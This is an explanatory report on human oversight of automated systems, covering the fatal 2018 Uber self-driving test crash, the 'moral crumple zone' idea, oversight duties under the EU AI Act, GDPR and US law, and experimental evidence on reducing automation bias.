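Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

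After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The operator's job

Vasquez was supposed to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, watch the road and the software's behaviour, and record unusual events on a tablet. She had to notice hazards for herself, so the absence of an alert was no reason to think the road was clear. Failing to see Herzberg, who was visible through the windscreen, was an omission error.

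Uber had good reason to expect such errors. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the company's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Laboratory experiments had already linked consistently reliable automation to complacency. Uber also allowed its operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, so a long shift cannot explain this crash. But months of uneventful trips may have affected how closely she watched.

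Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After a tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which also let it put more cars on the road. Pairs in Skitka's experiment missed about as many events as people working alone, so a second person might not have spotted Herzberg. But a colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed that Vasquez kept looking down.

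A camera inside the car also recorded her, but supervisors rarely reviewed its footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine. The number who were never caught is unknown, but managers had enough evidence from these 18 cases to know that the ban alone was not working.

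The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. On the final trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier loop, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

### The probable cause

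The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system, because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to inadequacies in Uber's safety culture, meaning the values and habits that shape how an organisation manages risk. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing, as contributing factors.

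Visual Expert, a specialist site that analysed the crash, argues that this conclusion contradicts the investigators' own account of how poorly people supervise automation. The conclusion and the account are compatible if "probable cause" means the failure closest to the collision, since that failure can have causes of its own. But the ranking affects how people read the findings, because a reader who sees only the first sentence will learn about the phone but not about the missing second operator.

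One board member, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg, described Uber as complacent too. In his view, the company removed the second person because testing had been going well, which was the same mistake he thought Vasquez had made.

The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones, not to decide legal fault. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### A guilty plea and no charge against Uber

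The first prosecutors to consider the case had previously worked with Uber, so they passed it to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter returning the case, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk gave no reasons in the letter. Eight months later, federal investigators adopted their report, which criticized Uber's risk assessment and supervision.

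Polk also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the collision video was probably misleading. Federal investigators had visited the road at night and found it much better lit than the video suggested. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid hitting her.

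Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, the offence of recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of death or injury. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation (Newsday, 2023).

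The plea meant that no trial tested the evidence about her phones. Records showed that her personal phone had streamed the television programme *The Voice* throughout the trip. In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), said that she was only listening to it, which Uber allowed, and that this phone lay on the passenger seat. They said she was looking at her work phone, near her right knee, because Uber required operators to monitor a constant stream of messages. If so, Uber had given her a reason to look away from the road.

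Vasquez had instead told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such use. The contradiction weakens her lawyers' account but does not disprove it, and the camera was not angled to show whether a phone was mounted on the console.

Uber faced consequences too, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. The governor had already suspended its permission to test there. The federal inquiry also obliged the company to explain its decisions in public.

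The same question arises when a driver has no employer. Newsday describes a 2019 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, ran a red light and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in what was believed to be the first felony case of its kind.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation. A "moral crumple zone" forms when people hold someone responsible for a failure even though that person had limited control over the system's behavior. That person is usually the operator nearest the accident, while the designers and managers who shaped the situation are further away and harder to see.

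Elish developed the idea from earlier disasters. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because their instruments gave them a false picture of the water level. Early headlines nonetheless blamed human error. Elish does not claim this happens after every accident. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public learned of the overdoses, months of investigation had traced them to the manufacturer's software.

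After the Tempe crash, blame quickly fell on the operator, Vasquez. Within days, the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. A preliminary federal report describing the software's failures came out two months later.

The concept fits the software's part in the crash well. Vasquez had no control over the repeated misclassification, the delay, the disabled Volvo brakes or the decision to send her out alone. The concept fits her part less well. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking at misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had an unobstructed view and could have braked at any time. She also had complete control over where she looked, at least at first.

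Elish would question whether that control was as real as it appears, because people are bad at supervising a nearly reliable machine and taking over in an emergency. The article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so it does not settle whether Vasquez was guilty. Elish claims that a fair account must also cover whether a person could reasonably be expected to do the job.

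### The case for holding the operator culpable

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. Uber had trained Vasquez to do this on a closed course, with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalking pedestrians, and had told operators not to use phones. Herzberg had never agreed to share the road with a test vehicle, and the operator paid to keep it from killing someone was one of her few protections.

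Choosing to watch a phone is also morally different from losing concentration, because nobody can concentrate on an uneventful road indefinitely, but a person can avoid using a phone. The programme began streaming before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why Vasquez turned it on. If she was watching it, that was her choice, even if Uber supervised her poorly.

This argument is persuasive about Vasquez if the prosecution was right about the phone, but it does little to excuse Uber. If she had been daydreaming with her eyes on the road, most people would blame her much less, yet the software, the staffing and the lack of supervision would have been the same. Uber's responsibility therefore cannot depend on how badly its operator behaved. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was "not a question of if but when" with only one employee in the car.

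Elish's view suggests dividing responsibility according to control. The engineers would be responsible for the delay, the managers for removing the second operator, and Vasquez for looking away, to the extent that a person could have stayed attentive. On the opposing view, the company and the operator could each be fully responsible for their own failures, so blaming the company more does not require blaming the operator less. Both views support a serious examination of Uber's conduct, and neither justifies limiting the criminal case to Vasquez.

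### Cameras that watch the operator

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system made by Nauto. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The operator was therefore monitored too, by a supervisor who received alerts.

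Such a system might have prevented Herzberg's death. Vasquez began her last long look down six seconds before impact, so a chime that sounded after three seconds would have come about three seconds before the collision. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, which would have left her less than a second to look up, see Herzberg and brake. An earlier intervention would have had a better chance. The 26.5-second glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash, enough time for a supervisor to call her in.

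But 16 of her last 23 glances lasted less than three seconds, and the same setting would have missed all 16. An operator could learn to look down briefly and often. An eye-tracking camera also cannot detect whether someone looking at the road is paying attention to it. The NTSB concluded only that the cameras and the second operator together begin to address the earlier failures of oversight.

The drawback for the operator is a camera pointed at their face for the whole driving shift. Uber called the new system a coaching tool, but its recordings can also support a dismissal or a prosecution. Supervisors had not used the footage of Vasquez to correct her, but it became evidence against her and appeared on national television. Footage can also help an operator. Vasquez's lawyers used it to argue that the phone near her knee was the black one she used for work. An employee who objects to the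 camera may have to quit, so agreeing to it is a weak form of consent.

Ordinary drivers now face similar monitoring. Since July 2026, the European Union's General Safety Regulation has required all newly registered cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Crash statistics probably can't show yet how well the requirement works. The rules forbid these systems from sharing the data they collect with third parties and require them to delete it immediately after processing. This design protects drivers' privacy much better than Uber's, but no supervisor will learn of a driver who ignores every warning.

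## What the law requires of human reviewers and of those who monitor

Prosecutors in Arizona examined what one operator had already done, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties in advance. Vendors of "high-risk" AI systems ("providers") must design them so that people can supervise them, and organisations that use such systems ("deployers") must appoint people who are able to do so. The Act does not govern British police forces or American schools, but its rules on human oversight are unusually detailed, and the failures in those places are a good test of them.

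### Article 14, clause by clause

The main duty falls on the provider. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Having a human reviewer therefore does not excuse a poor detector. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

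Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, and interpret its output correctly. Dawn Low worked several shifts on an Essex ward before learning what the camera's alert was, so until then she could do none of this. The 90% score alleged at Kenwood High School would also be easy to misinterpret.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. It doesn't require overseers to make good decisions, and experiments suggest that awareness does little. Skitka's participants knew that their aid could be wrong, but they still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The clause also leaves out the opposite error, in which a nurse ignores a true alarm after hundreds of needless ones, and it is unclear whether "output" includes a system's silence. A provider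 might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. A strict regulator could reply that the article requires *effective* oversight and ask for tests showing that operators catch mistakes, but the article sets no minimum score for such tests.

Overseers must be free to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". The Metropolitan Police's "general expectation" that officers will approach a person after a plausible match is formally compatible with this requirement, but it makes an alert harder to disregard.

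They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state". It is hard to say what this means for an alert system. Stopping the software ends the false alerts but also leaves the cameras unwatched, so stopping is safe only if somebody else starts watching them.

For remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. They can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to an explanatory recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

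Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately, but it does not require them to use different evidence. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. In London, officers' checks prevented at most a third of the possible mistaken stops. If two officers each wrongly confirmed two-thirds of false matches, and did so independently, both would wrongly confirm four in nine of them. But a second officer would probably have helped little when the software confused Shaun Thompson with his brother.

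National or EU law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Private companies cannot get this exemption, but the police can, even though a mistaken match by the police can lead to an arrest.

### The deployer's duties in Article 26

The organisation that uses the system decides who does the overseeing. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists its main duties:

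- It must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, and suspend use.
- It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
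- An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them.

"Authority" is probably the most useful word in the list. The safety staff in Baltimore County had the authority to cancel the Kenwood alert, but their cancellation did not stop the police response. A deployer that took Article 26 seriously would have to find out, before an emergency, which actions its reviewers' decisions can stop.

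The article does not specify how many alerts one person can handle or how long a reviewer needs to judge one. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A hospital could therefore appoint a trained and authorised nurse but give that nurse more alarms than anyone could answer, although a regulator might argue that the nurse lacked the necessary support.

### Which systems are high-risk

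The Act classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider intends, and advertising counts as evidence of that purpose. Putting a person in the process does not change the class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded newsletter, 2026). The table applies the law and the draft guidelines to the kinds of system in the earlier cases, assuming they are used in the EU.

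| System | Likely position | Oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned in public places unless a narrow exception applies, and high-risk if one does | 2 December 2027 |
| School gun detector that only alerts staff | Probably not high-risk | None |
| Gun detector intended to decide when police go out | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that analyses a patient's vital signs | High-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess | 2 August 2028 |
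| Self-driving software | Vehicle law, not Article 14, sets the requirements | No date in the Act |
| Camera that reports a distracted employee to a supervisor | Probably high-risk, as monitoring of workers | 2 December 2027 |

Surprisingly, a European school could install a gun detector like the one at Kenwood without anyone having duties under Articles 14 and 26. The Act's education category covers AI that monitors students for cheating in tests, but the draft excludes from it a system that monitors corridors and the cafeteria and alerts staff to bullying or harassment. A gun detector does a similar job, and because it identifies nobody, the biometric category does not cover it either. It could fall under the category for emergency services, but only if the provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to send them. Omnilert's product is close to meeting that condition, because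 one tap to confirm an alert may call the police.

For staff who use such a system, the main duty left in the Act concerns AI literacy. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.

The rules for police facial recognition are much stricter. Police may use it in real time in public places only to search for missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or safety or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The Met's list of about 16,800 people, which can include anyone wanted by the courts, would be hard to fit within these exceptions. Putting up signs would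 not change this because, under the draft, informing people is not enough to make them actively involved in their own identification.

Many of the bedside alarms that exhaust nurses probably fall outside the Act. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as a monitor that sounds whenever a heart rate passes 130. It is more likely to cover software that has learned to predict sepsis, or a camera system that measures pulse and breathing.

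### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most of these uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The ban on most real-time police facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

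The delay is longer for products already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments also let the European Commission limit particular duties, including those in Article 14, for medical devices and some other products if product-safety law already gives equal protection.

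### A decision that a person merely signs

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The person must still have safeguards under these exceptions. For contract and consent, the safeguards include the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

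Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives an organisation a reason to appoint someone who approves everything. Under the AI Act, adding a reviewer does not change a system's high-risk status.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that the applicant could then not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

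The judgment suggests a practical test for alerts, which is how often the people who receive them decide not to follow them. A guard who ejected everyone the software flagged would be in the same position as the lender in that case. In the London trials, officers dismissed 16 of 42 alerts, so they were not simply following the software. Baltimore County's safety staff pass very few alerts on to the police.

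It is uncertain how far courts would extend the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA's score predicted how a named person would behave, whereas a gun detector assesses an object in an unnamed person's hand. Police work also falls under a separate EU directive, which has its own restriction on solely automated decisions.

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When assessing this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act does not specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs, but ministers can define meaningful involvement through regulations.

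The same Act made many automated decisions easier to justify, because an organisation can now rely on most of the usual legal grounds if no sensitive data is involved. It must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records and facial images processed to identify people. Police have similar rules, but can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be too late for someone officers have already stopped in the street.

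### When consent is valid, and what an assessment must contain

Under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must actively give it, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The organisation must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. For sensitive data, consent must also be explicit.

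Consent is usually invalid when there is a clear imbalance of power, because someone who depends on an organisation may fear the consequences of refusing. The GDPR's recitals mention public authorities in particular. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for using facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held it invalid because the pupils depended on the school. Regulators take a similar view of employers, so an employer using a camera like the one Uber installed after the Tempe crash would usually need a legal ground other than consent.

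Consent can still be valid where people can refuse without any adverse consequences. For example, a driver might choose an optional drowsiness alert, or a nurse might agree to be filmed for a study knowing that managers will never learn who declined.

Hospitals seldom need to rely on consent to process data, because the law allows them to use health data to provide care. Human rights law and the rules on medical treatment also govern whether a camera in a patient's bedroom is acceptable, and a trust that satisfies one set of rules can still break another. An opt-out policy might therefore comply with data protection law without amounting to consent.

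Large-scale monitoring of a public place requires a data protection impact assessment, whatever the legal ground for the monitoring. The assessment must cover the purpose, necessity and proportionality of the processing, its risks, and the measures against them. The organisation must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. It must review the assessment when the risks change. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts monitoring.

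The AI Act also requires public bodies and some private ones to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using many high-risk systems. The assessment must cover how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. To describe oversight honestly, a deployer would have to say who reviews an alert, on what evidence, and what power they have to stop the response.

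### Green's case against oversight rules

The American scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some told officials they could depart from its advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

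Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell the difference. Green therefore also objects that requiring oversight that does not work gives the public false reassurance and lets governments adopt flawed systems they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the official who was supposed to catch the error takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it. This is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", except that here the law puts the person in that position.

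Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and approve or reject it before the agency goes ahead.

The evidence from alert systems supports only part of the first objection. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's reviewers discarded 96% of what the software flagged, and the district's staff cancelled the Kenwood alert within two minutes. Sending every detection straight to the police would have been far worse. People are very good at rejecting obvious false alerts, but they do much worse when two faces look alike, when the image is blurred, or when the system has raised no alert and they do not know there is anything to check. A policy that requires "human oversight" without distinguishing these tasks will overstate what reviewers can do in some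 of them.

Another reason to require a human decision-maker does not depend on accuracy. Someone the police have stopped by mistake needs to be able to explain the situation to a person who can listen and change the decision. Abolishing the requirement would not make agencies give up their software, and it could leave the monitored person with nobody to appeal to.

Green's second objection is harder to answer, but the AI Act meets it in part by also requiring providers to satisfy requirements on accuracy, data and risk management. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal similarly refused to accept officers' checks as a substitute for investigating bias in the software. But the Act does not generally require deployers to prove in advance that their operators catch errors. Green's demand for such evidence seems right for any system whose vendor cites human review as a reason to buy it, since a trial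 with test alerts would be a small burden compared with a wrongful armed stop.

### Overseeing the overseers

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are unreliable and tries to design institutions that account for this. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he separates two roles. In the first, there is no decision until a person makes one, as when an officer chooses to stop someone. In the second, a person corrects a decision the system has already made, such as an automatic lockdown. The second kind of overseer has less time and must notice the mistake before correcting it.

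Laux then borrows principles that democracies have long used to guard against incompetent or badly motivated people in power. Overseers should give reasons, hold the role for limited periods and make some decisions collectively, and others should be able to review what they did. A hospital could rotate its monitoring staff and have a panel review a sample of their decisions, but a nurse responding to a cardiac arrest has no time for a collective decision.

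Laux also contributed to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Its framework separates the real-time overseer, who can override a single output, from people who look for patterns across many outputs and from compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. Its test of oversight is whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that test, the managers in Aurora, Colorado, had failed even before the patient died, because they knew that technicians were not monitoring alarms properly and could not show that anyone had checked for improvement.

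*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examines why human oversight is so often nominal. It defines oversight as meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decision, and rejects several common assumptions about how oversight works. Operators who are allowed to override a system may not feel free to do so, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right or feel unqualified to challenge it. A system may also fail to hand over control when it meets something unusual, because many systems cannot detect the limits of their own competence.

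The paper describes software that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. For such cases, the EDPS recommends "a presumption of automation by default", under which the deployer would treat the system as if it were acting alone and provide effective safeguards. The paper does not offer this presumption as an interpretation of the law, but adopting it would remove much of the incentive to appoint a token human reviewer.

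The paper recommends that systems show confidence scores so that operators can judge how reliable an output is. This needs care in alert-based monitoring. A score can help if it reflects how often similar alerts have turned out to be true, but the 90% alleged at Kenwood would not have reflected that.

### The United States

No general federal law in the United States requires human oversight of alert systems. A school's duties come mostly from its contract with the vendor and from laws much older than the software, and courts usually apply them after someone has been harmed.

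A contract can set response times, error rates and who must pass on a cancellation, but the school and the vendor negotiate it without the pupils. Pupils can sue for negligence if they can show that someone owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it and caused them harm. A jury might find it careless to send alerts to a principal who could miss the cancellation. However, immunity rules often protect public bodies, and these rules differ between states.

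The Fourth Amendment limits what police can do with an alert. To stop someone briefly, officers need reasonable suspicion based on specific facts. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that police could not stop and search a young man at a bus stop based only on an anonymous tip that he had a gun. A lawyer could argue that an unchecked software alert is no better than such a tip. But the court left open whether school officials could conduct protective searches on weaker information, so the ruling does not settle a case like Kenwood.

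*United States v. Hensley* (1985) also bears on the lost cancellation. Under that ruling, officers can rely on a bulletin from colleagues if those who issued it had reasonable suspicion. If the issuers did not, the stop is unlawful, although the officers who made it may have a good-faith defence. Someone whose rights were violated could therefore get no damages from the officers who handcuffed them. To win a claim against the county under federal civil rights law, that person would have to show that the county's own policy or custom caused the violation, and a single mistake by an employee is usually not enough.

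Consumer law can apply to companies directly. The Federal Trade Commission, which later acted against Evolv over its claims for weapons scanners, brought a case about alerts in 2023. It alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to flag suspected shoplifters without properly testing its accuracy or training staff to expect false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security in its shops. The case came close to imposing a duty of oversight, because the Commission treated poor training and the failure to check for errors as unfair to the people being monitored.

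Settlements can create duties too. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him with a shoplifter. When he settled his lawsuit in 2024, the city agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly followed one. The line-up rule matters because a witness who sees a lookalike chosen by software may confirm the software's mistake. The rule requires independent evidence, which Article 14's two-person check does not, but it binds only one police force.

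American law gives some injured people a way to seek compensation, which the AI Act itself does not. The EU is extending its product liability rules to software sold from 9 December 2026, so people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm or property damage caused by a defective product. Someone whom police stopped for ten frightening minutes and then released would usually have no claim under those rules.

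## Design measures that keep a person attentive and answerable

The AI Act requires effective oversight but mostly leaves vendors and their customers to work out how to achieve it. Psychologists have tested some measures in experiments, usually with students. The case for organisational measures comes mainly from accidents, and the case for measures that protect monitored people rests largely on judgment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, so an employer that only trains its operators does not address the other two causes.

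### Accountability for accuracy, not speed

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid and told some of them they would have to answer for their performance. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to answer for response speed, or for how well they kept a symbol on a moving target, did not reduce errors. This makes sense because checking a gauge takes time and draws attention away from the target.

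A school that buys a gun detector for its speed may also want to judge reviewers on speed, but the experiment suggests that this would not make them check more carefully. It would be better to ask reviewers to account for their accuracy, counting both missed guns and false alerts. A reviewer who has to explain only missed guns has an incentive to forward anything doubtful.

Accountability may affect professionals less than students, perhaps because professionals already expect to answer for their work. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that assigning accountability to airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and work carefully. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students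 did a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Accountability removed the extra errors that students otherwise made with the less reliable aid.

There is little evidence on how accountability affects people working with automation, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies on the subject and noted that in past research an experimenter had been present as an authority figure. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner, and told half of them to expect an interview and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, but this could be because the first group thought it was being watched rather than because it expected to explain itself.

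Wilkins also cites a review of accountability research outside automation. It found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves to an audience they did not know. An employer could apply this by having someone outside the team regularly question operators about a random sample of their decisions. This takes supervisors' time, but it would have addressed Uber's lack of routine checks on its operators.

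Accountability also has to match what a person can control. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. At Kenwood High School, for example, the cancellation was not on the principal's screen, and making the principal more accountable would not have changed that.

### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

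An operator cannot copy a system's answer before seeing it, so some designs delay showing it. Researchers call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance in this way "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

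The table shows what happened on the questions that the AI got wrong.

| What participants saw | Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI suggestion | – | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing design | 48% | 27% |

Forcing helped people on questions the AI got wrong, but they did best on these questions with no AI at all. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so operators' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an interface is safe.

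The benefit may not carry over to harder judgments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that standard, a clear close-up helps a gun-alert reviewer because one look may show whether the object is a gun, but a paragraph explaining the software's reasoning probably does not help.

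Withholding part of an explanation to make people think is less promising. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one on finding the shortest route through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can add mental load and worsen performance. A 30-second wait would be intolerable for a gun alert and impossible in a car.

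An alert system can withhold the score, the box drawn around the object and any earlier reviewer's decision until the reviewer has recorded what the person seems to be holding. This hides only part of the system's output, because the reviewer still knows that the software flagged the image. For facial recognition, an officer could note differences between the two faces before seeing the similarity score. Nobody appears to have tested either method on real alerts.

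### Training that includes failures

Warning people that a system can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and the researchers warned all the students to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

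In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were small, so these figures represent about eight people and two people. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failed to notice in time. The warned students had evidently learned from the first miss what the others learned in training. A school or hospital should not wait for its staff to learn this way, because the first missed event may be a shooting or a cardiac arrest.

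The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students followed it, and the groups barely differed. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong but had not used it. An earlier study by the same research group trained students with wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Trainees therefore need to see both kinds of failure.

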